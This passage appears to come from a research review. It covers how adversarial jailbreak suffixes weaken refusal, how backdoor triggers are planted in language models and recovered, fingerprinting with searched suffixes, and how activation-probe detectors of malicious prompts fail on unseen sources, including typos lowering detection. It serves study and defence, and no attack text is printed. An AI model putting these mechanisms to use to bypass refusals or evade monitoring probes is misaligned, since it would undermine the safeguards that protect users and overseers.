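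These are correlations, and the push in particular may be an effect of compliance rather than a cause. A model that is about to comply will probably show less activation along the refusal direction, whatever caused it to comply. Ball and colleagues therefore tried rephrasing requests to change how strongly the requests activate refusal, and separately changed the search objective to favor the internal shifts in the table. Both interventions changed success slightly in the predicted direction. For the search, they compared several settings, so selection may account for part of the improvement.

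Other interventions had larger effects. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) covers jailbreaks in general, meaning any prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. A direction extracted from one type of jailbreak could weaken very different types, which suggests that they share a mechanism. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* describes pruning Llama-3.1-8B to remove a shared mechanism for producing many kinds of harmful content. The suffix's harmfulness score on held-out requests fell from 0.281 to 0.002. The attack clearly needs this mechanism, but any other attack would too, so the result doesn't show how the suffix gets past the refusal.

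### Dominating the model's attention

Another explanation concerns attention, the operation by which a language model draws information from earlier tokens when it processes the current one. In a chat model, a few fixed marker tokens separate the user's message from the reply, and the suffix comes just before them. Ben-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, argue that an effective suffix makes the model draw mainly on the suffix, and less on the request, when it processes these markers.

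Part of their evidence is correlational. Suffixes that work on more requests tend to dominate more strongly. They also intervened by blocking attention to the suffix and by copying internal activations from one run to another, and concluded that the attack depends on attention to the suffix. A mitigation that weakens the suffix's dominance at least halved the attack's success rate. This supports the causal claim, but they tested the mitigation only on suffixes made beforehand, and an attacker could search for new ones on the modified model.

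The two explanations are compatible. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that suffix tokens tend to become attention sinks, tokens that receive far more attention than their content warrants. Weakening their influence cut attack success by up to 84%, and strengthening it raised success. The researchers traced the effect to the refusal direction, which the sinks suppress a little more at each layer. The suffix would then weaken refusal by acting through attention.

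### Features or noise

Ilyas and colleagues' argument about image classifiers may help explain why such strings work. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each training image slightly so that a trained classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabeled it as that class. To a person, the result looks mislabeled, with dogs marked as cats and ships as frogs. But a new classifier trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave all images of a given class the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the new classifier still scored 43.7%.

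The slight changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the new class. Ilyas and colleagues call these non-robust features, because they help predict the label but a small change can reverse them. This also explains why attacks transfer between models, since models trained separately on similar data will learn many of the same patterns. Among five network designs, transferred attacks most often fooled those that learned most from the relabeled images. The interpretation remains contested, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether patterns extracted from supervised classifiers count as real, useful features.

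Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, apply the idea to suffixes. They collected harmless questions with harmless answers in a fixed style, such as a poem or a list of points, and searched for a suffix that produces that style. The suffixes worked on other harmless questions, and some also weakened refusals, although the search had used no harmful text. The list suffix weakened refusals on both Llama-2 and Mistral, while the poem suffix weakened them on Mistral but had a 0% success rate on Llama-2. Some suffixes found by searching on harmful examples also gave answers to harmless questions a recognizable style, such as that of a programming tutorial, but others had no effect that Zhao and colleagues could identify.

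This is good evidence that at least some suffixes have a consistent meaning for the model. But "feature" has a weaker sense here than in the image experiments. For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is a pattern in the data that predicts the correct label, and a suffix that produces lists doesn't predict anything about the request. A closer counterpart to the experiment with relabeled images would train a second model on text in which only the suffixes carry the relevant information, then test it on ordinary text.

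Poor transfer is the main difficulty for the features view. If suffixes exploited patterns that every model learns from text, they should work on most models, and they don't. One possible reply is that some targets are hard to attack with any suffix, which would hide a shared feature. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked better on the less resistant Qwen2.5-3B than suffixes from Qwen2.5-3B worked on Llama-3.2-1B, so the target matters at least as much as the source. Another possible reply is that models may share features only to the extent that their training was similar, as with Vicuna and ChatGPT.

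The second reply has experimental support. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell et al. (2026) trained models on harmless outputs from other models to make their internal representations more alike, and jailbreaks then transferred more often. They also found that jailbreaks in natural language, such as those that assign the model a persona, transfer far more often than those written in a cipher. The cipher jailbreaks seem to depend on quirks of one model. The study isn't specific to searched suffixes, but gibberish suffixes plausibly depend on such quirks too.

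A suffix probably relies on both a real feature of the model and a quirk. The feature is the model's way of refusing, which is common to many requests and explains why the suffix works on new ones. The tokens that affect refusal may work only with one model's weights, which would make them what Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs. This would explain why a suffix found on 25 requests can work on hundreds of others but fail on a larger model from the same family.

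### The best of many runs

Published success rates often describe the best suffix from several searches. Zou and colleagues report the best of two or three suffixes for most models. As a baseline for their own method, Zhao and colleagues generated 1,000 suffixes with Zou and colleagues' search, tried them all on AdvBench's 520 requests and kept the best, which succeeded on 76.7% of the requests with Llama2-7B.

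Chance can explain only a little of the best suffix's lead over weaker ones. With 520 requests, the standard error is about 1.9 points, so if all 1,000 suffixes were equally good, we would expect the best to score about six points above the average. A developer who wants to know how well a model withstands attack should look at the best suffix, because an attacker can choose it too. But whether searched strings usually generalize depends on the average run, for which the figures are much lower.

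Meade and colleagues searched for three suffixes on Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B jointly, and two of the three produced no harmful answers from either model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports success rates of 2 to 6% for the same kind of attack on Llama-2, depending on where the requests came from. Ball and colleagues tried 2,000 suffixes, each found by searching on a single request, on 20 requests that Llama-3.2-1B refuses without a suffix. On average, a suffix worked on 1.4% of the 20 requests.

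## Tests with a known answer: planted triggers and model identification

Researchers can measure whether an adversarial suffix or fact prompt works, but they have no correct string to compare it with. They can create one by planting a backdoor, which means training the model to give a chosen output when the input contains a hidden pattern, in this case a chosen phrase called the trigger. The training data also includes ordinary examples so that the model otherwise behaves normally. Other people then search for the trigger. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which concerns image models, recommends such tests because the experimenters know the trigger and can therefore tell whether an explanation of the model's behavior is causally correct. It adds that many real faults probably don't resemble planted ones.

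### The Trojan Detection Challenge

In 2023, the machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted a competition of this kind, the Trojan Detection Challenge ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in Pythia models, ten for each of 100 outputs. One trigger, a sentence about investing income, made the model output a harmful computer command. Competitors received all 100 outputs, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights from before and after the planting. They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

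Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. The success score measures how closely the model's output matches the target when the input is the string that a competitor found. The recall score measures how closely the found strings match the planted triggers. For an output with $m$ planted triggers $t_1, \dots, t_m$, it is

$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{s \in S} \text{BLEU}(s, t_j)$$

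Here $S$ is the set of strings submitted for that output. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many short word sequences two texts share. Each planted trigger thus counts by its closest match. These are the results for the model with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Search method | Success | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues' | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| Zou and colleagues', public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
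| ARCA, another token search | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| Zou and colleagues', winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |

Maloyan and colleagues put the best recall at around 0.16. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), the winning team, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that no competitor exceeded 17%. They also report that nobody identified any of the planted triggers. Recall was still above zero because BLEU gives credit for a few shared words, so even random sentences similar to the known triggers score between 0.14 and 0.17.

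The two scores are also nearly unrelated across methods. Between the first and last rows, success rises from 3% to almost 99%, while recall rises by less than four points. ARCA has the second-highest success and the lowest recall. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) conjectures that the gap grows with model size but leaves testing this to future work.

### Many strings for one output

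A rough count shows why the gap is so wide. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about $10^{47}$ strings. If only one in $10^{20}$ of these produced a given output, about $10^{27}$ strings would work, compared with the ten that the organizers planted.

A search could still find a planted trigger if training had made it the best-scoring string. Straznickas and colleagues checked this by starting their search at triggers they already knew. In the final competition model, only about 33% were local optima, meaning that the search found no better string nearby. For the other two thirds, a search that began at the right answer would have left it for a wrong one with a better score, and more computing time can't fix this. In the development-phase model, only 5.5% of the triggers were local optima. Maloyan and colleagues also tried other scores, but none of them singled out the planted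 triggers.

The strings found by the search may still depend on the planted backdoors. When Straznickas and colleagues started the search from the planted trigger for one output, they found a string for an unrelated output much faster, sometimes in one to three steps. They suspect that training had linked the backdoors inside the model, but they don't know how. Running the same search on the original Pythia, which has no backdoors, would be a useful control. If strings for the same outputs are equally easy to find there, the backdoors don't explain why the strings work.

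Even a real backdoor responds to more than its planted trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to print a hostile sentence after a five-token trigger, then tested them with random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed three or more, and the backdoor in Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trigger, chosen by the researchers, could also set off planted backdoors.

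A string that produces the output may therefore be the planted trigger, a variant of it, or something unrelated, and its success rate doesn't distinguish these cases. Success is also limited evidence when nobody planted a trigger. A prompt that makes BERT name the right birthplace shows that BERT can produce the answer with that prompt, but its wording is poor evidence of what BERT normally relies on.

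### What makes recovery succeed

Later methods recover triggers more often because they use information beyond the output itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the model's memory of its training data. Models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor, and these examples contain the trigger. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message, and generate 510 texts with different sampling settings.
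2. Collect the pieces of text that recur in them.
3. Put each piece in front of ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to the piece when processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its output differs from the usual one.
4. Test the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

This flagged 36 of 41 models with the fixed hostile output and none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. For all 12 Phi-4-mini models, the reconstructed trigger was identical to the planted one. For the 12 Llama-3.1-8B models, the average similarity was 0.65, where 1 means identical.

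The method works because its candidates come from text that the model has memorized, which excludes nearly all the strings that work by accident. However, in one of six models trained to write insecure code after a trigger, it returned a string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code but looked nothing like the planted trigger. The method also fails if the model hasn't memorized the training examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorization in a backdoor of their own.

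Clean examples of the target class can help in searching a classifier for a planted trigger. Many ordinary words push a sentiment classifier towards "negative", and the search will find those first. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal activations for each candidate with those for clean examples of the class, in order to pass over candidates that merely resemble the class. It reports recovering the true trigger phrases.

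Short triggers are much easier to recover. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares two methods on triggers that make a model's answers longer. Both always recovered the single word "seriously". On the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", the better method scored between 24 and 30 out of 30, depending on the model and dataset, and the other scored between 7 and 19. *CSO-LLM* (2026) also found the largest differences between methods on the longer trigger. A program can try every token in a vocabulary as a trigger, but it can't try every sentence, and the triggers in the 2023 challenge were sentences.

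A fuller record of the model's output also narrows the search. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) describes a search that uses the model's scores for every possible next token instead of just the text. Those tens of thousands of scores contain far more information about the input than a short output does, and the search recovered some backdoor triggers exactly. It did much worse on ordinary text containing personal details, where it recovered only about 3% of the tokens outside those details.

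When the trigger is a topic instead of a phrase, there is no exact string to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) planted three simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, such as a fixed refusal whenever a request concerned fruit. Knowing only a backdoor's output, they searched for a vector that would produce that output when added to the model's internal activations. They then compared the vector with a catalog of the model's labeled features. This revealed all three triggers, including one that a researcher had designed and hidden from another.

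The method failed in more realistic tests. One vector made the unmodified model answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons, but none of the features closest to that vector concerned Mars. As in the 2023 challenge, the search found something that produced the output without revealing what normally causes it. Qin and colleagues regard their successes as weak evidence, partly because the fixed responses mentioned the topics that triggered them.

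Haselhorst and colleagues aim only to find prompts close to the trigger. They train a clean model to match the suspect model's internal activations on harmless prompts, then look for other prompts where the two still differ. One of their backdoors responds to gushing enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The two models differed most on prompts with the trigger, but related prompts also ranked high, which could help an investigator narrow the search. The method needs a clean model for comparison and test prompts that include some close to the trigger.

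Finding a backdoor's output may be enough to tell whether a model has one. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) relies on the fact that training a model on a fixed output ties that output's tokens to one another. For each token in the vocabulary, the method starts replies to harmless prompts with that token and checks whether the model continues them all with the same text. Across 153 models, it gave a backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a clean one about 98% of the time, compared with 61% for methods that search for the trigger. It did less well on Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, detecting between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in the three model families where it finished in time.

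### A suffix that identifies one model

Model identification also has a known answer, but here the string should work on one model and fail on all others. A company may suspect that an online service is running its model without permission, but it can only send the service messages and read the replies. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) use Zou and colleagues' search to check this. They choose a random number, such as 314, and search for a suffix that makes the company's model answer 314 when asked for a random string of three digits. If the service also answers 314 when given the same prompt, it is probably running that model.

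They searched for 100 suffixes per setting and collected ten answers to each. The table gives the share of valid answers from the right model that matched the target, and the published false positive rate for other models, both in percent.

| Model | Digits | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 3 | 99.3 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 4 | 95.2 | 0.20 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 5 | 76.8 | 0.001 |
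| Guanaco-7B | 4 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4 | 97.0 | 0.01 |

With four digits, a match from the Llama suffix is about 476 times as likely if the service runs the model as if it doesn't ($95.2 / 0.20$). If the company had put the chance that the service runs the model at 1% beforehand, one match would raise it to about 83%. The five-digit rate of 0.001% is less certain than it looks, because it is the chance rate. Gubri and colleagues report either the observed rate or the chance rate, whichever is higher, and 1,000 answers from each of nine other models are too few to measure a rate that low.

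Random targets are a good control because the chance of a lucky match is known in advance. Let $T$ be the target, drawn uniformly from the $10^N$ strings of $N$ digits, and let $A$ be another model's answer. If $A$ does not depend on $T$, then

$$P(A = T) = \sum_a P(A = a) \cdot 10^{-N} = 10^{-N}$$

This holds even if the other model's answers are not random, and they often aren't. When Gubri and colleagues asked Vicuna-7B for four random digits without a suffix, it always answered "1234". The experimenter invents the answer, so there is also no labeled dataset whose artifacts the suffix could exploit. A match rate well above $10^{-N}$ on another model must mean that the suffix carries information about the target.

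Some suffixes contained clues to the target number. One suffix searched on Llama-2 for the target 4713 contained "forty", "seven" and "XIII", and Guanaco-13B reliably inferred the number from it. This resembles the AutoPrompt string in which "consecrated" led BERT to answer "bishop". Gubri and colleagues therefore barred digits and 445 related words from the search. In a separate comparison with four-digit targets, this cut the false positive rate for the Llama suffixes from 3.82% to 0.13%, while barring only digits cut it to 1.35%. Even 0.13% is 13 times the chance rate, so the suffixes may still contain a little information about the target.

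When the search can't include the answer in the string, the strings it finds mostly exploit quirks of one model. Suffixes that worked on a 7B model never worked on the 13B model of the same family. Gubri and colleagues ran the search for three times as many steps as Zou and colleagues and welcomed the overfitting. A search could also find a string that reliably made Llama-2 output 314, even though nobody had planted that response. So a string that makes a suspect model print a harmful command doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, although a command may be harder to force than a number from a model already asked for digits.

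### Changed settings and altered models

A service may run the right model with different settings. Gubri and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Below a temperature of 1, the Llama suffixes still produced the target at least 81% of the time. Higher temperatures lowered this rate, but few services would use a temperature of 2, where the model failed to give a valid four-digit answer 35% of the time. Changing top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, never lowered the rate below 90%.

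System prompts, the instructions a developer places before the conversation, are a more serious problem. Gubri and colleagues tried eight besides the default, and the suffixes worked well with only some of them. In a later test of similar suffixes, *SRAF* (2025) reports a success rate of only 18% with a system prompt about taxes. Searching on several conversation formats and related models at once raised this to 72%. If the true positive rate is as low as 18%, the company learns very little from a failure to match. If it had thought there was a 50% chance that the service was running the model, it would still put the chance at about 45%.

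Fine-tuning can remove the signal altogether. *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) found that TRAP suffixes for Llama and Mistral never produced the target on Guanaco and Zephyr, which other developers had fine-tuned from those models. This is consistent with TRAP's stated aim of verifying an exact match, but makes it unsuitable for tracing derived models. ProFLingo, another method based on searched prompts, did little better. Its Llama prompts succeeded 14% of the time on Guanaco but 20% of the time on a Mistral model, which isn't derived from Llama. *EverTracer* (2025) found that deleting even a few characters could disable ProFLingo's prompts.

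These tests cover changes that someone might make for ordinary reasons, but a service that wants to hide its model's origin can do more. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten identification methods, including ProFLingo but not TRAP, against a host that knows how each method works. For nine of them, at least 94% of the identifying queries failed, while the model remained useful to ordinary users. Searched strings are especially vulnerable because they look so unlike normal text that a host can recognize them.

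## Detectors of malicious prompts on unseen sources

Companies that deploy language models want to catch malicious messages before the model acts on them. One method that needs little extra compute uses the model's own activations, which are vectors of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer. A small classifier uses one of these vectors to label the message harmful or harmless. Some developers also add a probe string after the message, such as an instruction to classify it, and take the vector from the end of that string.

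The usual classifier is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the vector by a learned coefficient and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j h_j(x)$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the $j$-th number in the activation vector for message $x$, $w_j$ is its coefficient, $b$ is a constant, and $d$ is the length of the vector (4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B). The detector flags a message if its score $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious message scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't depend on the threshold.

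These detectors are learned probes, not searched strings. Training adjusts thousands of coefficients, and researchers wrote the added strings by hand. But both detectors and searched strings may succeed on a labeled set by exploiting dataset artifacts, and researchers have tested these detectors on more unseen sources than they have most searched strings.

### Leaving out one source at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and instructions hidden in emails or in a software tool's output. The harmless ones include business emails and ordinary requests to an assistant.

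Fomin tested linear probes with ordinary cross-validation and with a held-out-source test called leave-one-dataset-out. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts together, splits them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every source appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out trains on all the datasets but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset.

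| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, held-out source | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The scores in the last row imply a gap of about 16.9.) On Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a harmless prompt outscores a malicious one rises from 0.4% to 8.8% on unseen sources. The probe still scored 0.997 on official test sets from sources it had trained on, so the increase comes from the change of source rather than from chance fit to the training data.

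The effect varied greatly between sources. The table gives accuracy in percent on Llama-3.1-8B. The two columns use different samples from each source, so small differences mean little.

| Source | Contents | Source in training | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | injections and harmless prompts | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Enron | harmless business emails | 99.2 | 82.6 |
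| SafeGuard | attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The gap also varied between models. When InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in tool output, was left out of training, the probe caught 98.9% of its attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. A developer therefore can't use the average gap to predict how well a probe will work on a particular new source.

Part of the gap may come from how Fomin calculates the AUC. The held-out-source figure pools scores from a different probe for each source, and these scores may be on different scales. Two probes could each rank their own source well and still give a poor pooled AUC. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) repeated the test on 29 datasets in *Latent Undertow* and found a clear example, a probe combining activations from many tokens that had an average AUC of 0.918 within the sources that contain both classes but a pooled AUC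 of 0.810. Differences in scale also matter in use, because a company has to set its threshold before it knows what the new messages look like. In Fomin's data, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the source. An evaluation described in *Confidently Wrong* (2026) therefore checks whether a threshold chosen to give few false alarms still works on held-out sources.

Relying on an ordinary test can also lead to choosing the wrong detector. In *Speculative Probing* (2026), the probe that did best on one collection of unsafe prompts fell from 80.5% to 69.0% on a second. Another detector, which had done less well on the first collection, scored 79.0% on the second.

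### When the source gives away the label

After merging two similar datasets, Fomin had 17 sources. Six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. In these single-class sources, anything that identifies the source also identifies the label. For example, all the Mosscap prompts come with the same system prompt about a secret password. A probe that recognizes this system prompt gets every Mosscap example right, whether or not the user's message is an attack. This is the same kind of artifact as "nobody" in SNLI, except that it comes from combining datasets, each of which may be sound on its own.

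A linear classifier trained to identify a prompt's source from the same Llama activations was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. The detector could therefore be using the source, though this result doesn't prove that it does.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B using only two sources, ordinary instructions from Alpaca and harmful questions from BeaverTailsEval. It scored 99.5% on new prompts from those sources but caught only 41.7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. A probe trained on Fomin's much more varied collection, with AdvBench left out, caught 90.8%. The two setups differ in other ways too, but the wider range of sources probably accounts for much of the improvement, because no single quirk of style then separates the classes.

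Wang and colleagues also tested what such probes rely on. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench correctly labeled only 20.6% of these edited AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then reworded the edited prompts, the probe labeled 96.0% of them correctly, so the phrasing had mattered more than the content. Consistent with this, a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on most pairs of sources.

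Using sources that contain both malicious and harmless prompts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Fomin has six such sources, one of which is 95% malicious. On the other five, accuracy averaged 12.5 points lower when the source was left out of training. The harmful and harmless prompts within one dataset may also differ in style, and a new dataset may contain kinds of attack that the others lack. When Fomin left out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

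### Coefficient retention

To find out which features depend on a single source, Fomin used sparse autoencoders. These networks convert an activation vector into a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time, and ideally each stands for one concept. Fomin trained a linear probe on the features, then trained it again with each dataset left out. The retention of feature $j$ is

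$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the feature's coefficient after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its coefficient after training without dataset $i$. In this invented example with three datasets, both features start with a coefficient of 4.0:

| | Without dataset A | Without dataset B | Without dataset C | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 / 4.0 = 0.90 |
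| Second feature | 4.1 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 0.4 / 4.0 = 0.10 |

Nearly all of the second feature's weight comes from dataset B. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. This includes negative retention, where the feature switches from evidence of harm to evidence of harmlessness.

Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends on the cutoff, ranging on Llama from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama features were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones across the collection, so simply comparing the two classes would have made them look like good signs of an attack.

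However, low retention does not prove that a feature is an artifact. Mosscap accounted for more of the Llama shortcuts than any other dataset, and it is also almost the only source of attempts to extract a password. A feature that responds to such attempts would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, even though it detects a real sign of an attack. A feature that responds to the repeated system prompt, which is an artifact, would also lose most of its weight, so retention cannot be used to distinguish the two.

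The shortcuts don't explain the gap either. Removing all 14 from the Llama probe lowered its average AUC on unseen sources only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features seem to carry the same information, and Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the failure.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes and training against a classifier that predicts the source. The best remedy, removing the shortcut features on Gemma, raised accuracy on unseen sources by 0.7 points. The most informative remedy removed the 16 directions in the Llama activations that best identify the source. This lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by 0.02. The effect varied across datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on one set of malicious emails and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin concludes that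 the directions that identify the source overlap with those that identify harm. This overlap is hard to avoid when so many sources contain only one class, because whatever separates malicious prompts from harmless ones also helps to separate the sources.

### What carries over to searched strings

The problem with the data applies fully to searched strings. A search on a collection like Fomin's would reward a string that makes the model's output depend on whether the text looks like an office email. Five tokens are enough for that, so a string's small capacity doesn't prevent the problem.

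The held-out-source test also works for searched strings, since it uses only the detector's output. It would require running the search once for each source, with that source left out. The size of the gap found for linear probes can't be assumed for strings, because the two may exploit different regularities. Coefficient retention has no direct counterpart for strings. One could check whether the search finds the same tokens when a source is left out, but very different strings can have the same effect.

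### Adding a question after the message

Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether prompts were safe. Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly for 99.8% of AdvBench and 99.5% of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, where their probes had failed. This suggests that the model can tell harmful from harmless requests, but that the activations at the end of a message don't encode the distinction in a form that carries over to new sources. Wang and colleagues don't report the models' answers for the edited prompts, which would have been the harder test.

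Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, had already combined direct questions with probes. Using GPT-4o, they added an instruction after each passage, such as one to say whether the passage contains violence, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token. The instruction helped most when there were few training examples. They also trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on one conversation format and tested them on another. In all four comparisons, the probe with the instruction did at least as well on the new data as the probe without it. They suggest that the instruction makes the model gather information from the whole passage at the final token, but they didn't test suffixes without a question or instruction.

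David and colleagues did use such a suffix, but to make a probe less sensitive to typos. A few ordinary typos near the end of a message cut the probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a threshold that falsely flags 1% of harmless messages. Typos disturb the activations mainly at the affected token and a few tokens after it, so the researchers added a neutral suffix of about 30 tokens and took the activations from its end. With the suffix, typos lowered the detection rate by only 0.6 percentage points. At the original position, typos reduced a more powerful classifier's detection rate as much as the linear probe's, so the improvement came from changing the position.

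The neutral suffix also helped on unseen sources without typos, raising accuracy from 77.5% to 81.5% and the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate from 38.9% to 47.2%. But David and colleagues tried only one wording, so their result doesn't show whether another would have done better.

### Which part of the suffix matters

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, compared seven suffixes written by hand and left searching for better ones to future work. They trained a new probe for each suffix and ran held-out-source tests on 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts. The suffixes have similar lengths and all begin with "CRITICAL REMINDER". The table gives the change in AUC, in points, compared with no suffix, averaged over the nine datasets. Malicious prompts are always compared against the same pool of harmless ones.

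| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States an unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Asks the model to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Asks for a yes-or-no kind of decision in prose | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Asks it to classify by grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Asks it to classify by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
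| Asks it to classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Asks it to classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

David and Fomin conclude that asking for a classification produces the gain, and that the choice of classes hardly matters. The best evidence is that the meaningless labels A and B did about as well as "malicious" and "benign". On Llama and Gemma, a statistical test showed that the difference was within two points. The off-topic suffix was a control for the effect of adding any text, and on Llama it had no effect on average.

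The results on Llama fit this conclusion less well than they first appear to. Four suffixes ask the model to classify in the same format, but their effects range from −1.56 to +3.82. David and Fomin tried one sentence of each kind, so some of these differences may come from the wording rather than the kind of request. The poor result for "read carefully" also depends on one dataset, Mosscap, where the suffix lowered the AUC from 82.8 to 63.4. Over the other eight datasets, it raised the AUC by an average of 1.9 points, and on two of the hardest it achieved more than 70% of the gain from the malicious-or-benign question.

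The results for Gemma are the strongest evidence that almost any suffix will do. David and Fomin computed a malicious direction for this model from average activations, in the same way as the refusal direction, using all but one of the malicious sources. They then ranked the prompts from the remaining source by how far they lie along this direction. The AUC was 0.74 without a suffix and about 0.93 with any of the suffixes. The directions for different sources were almost independent without a suffix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18 (1 means the same direction), but the similarity rose to 0.90 with the suffixes that ask for a classification.

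This large improvement mostly disappears in the trained detector. The ordinary linear probe on Gemma averaged 91.7 without a suffix, and the suffixes in the table added between 0.4 and 3.2 points. Training on several sources had apparently corrected most of what a suffix corrects in the simple average. On Llama and Qwen, the malicious direction transferred well without a suffix, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.96, and adding one made little difference.

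The benefit is also smaller where the detector is already good. Qwen's AUC averaged 94.2 without a suffix and rose by about one point at most. On AdvBench, all three models started at about 98, which left little room for improvement. Some results got worse. For example, Llama's AUC on Jayavibhav fell from 95.4 to 93.5 with the malicious-or-benign question.

Many production detectors combine activations from all tokens instead of using one position. David and Fomin tested four such designs at two layers of each model. Across the 24 results, the off-topic fact raised the AUC by an average of 0.9 points, and the malicious-or-benign question raised it by 1.25. A sentence unrelated to the task therefore produced about three quarters of the gain. That sentence still begins with "CRITICAL REMINDER", though, and no control omits those words.

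The suffix's wording has a clearer effect at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the Llama probe caught an average of 31% of attacks without a suffix, 50% with the malicious-or-benign question and 22% with the A-or-B question. The malicious-or-benign question, which names the real classes, beat the A-or-B question on all nine datasets. It also did better on Gemma, by a smaller margin (42% against 35%), but the wording made no difference on Qwen. These rates are noisy because they depend on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. Even so, a company that can tolerate few false alarms has reason to choose the suffix's wording carefully.

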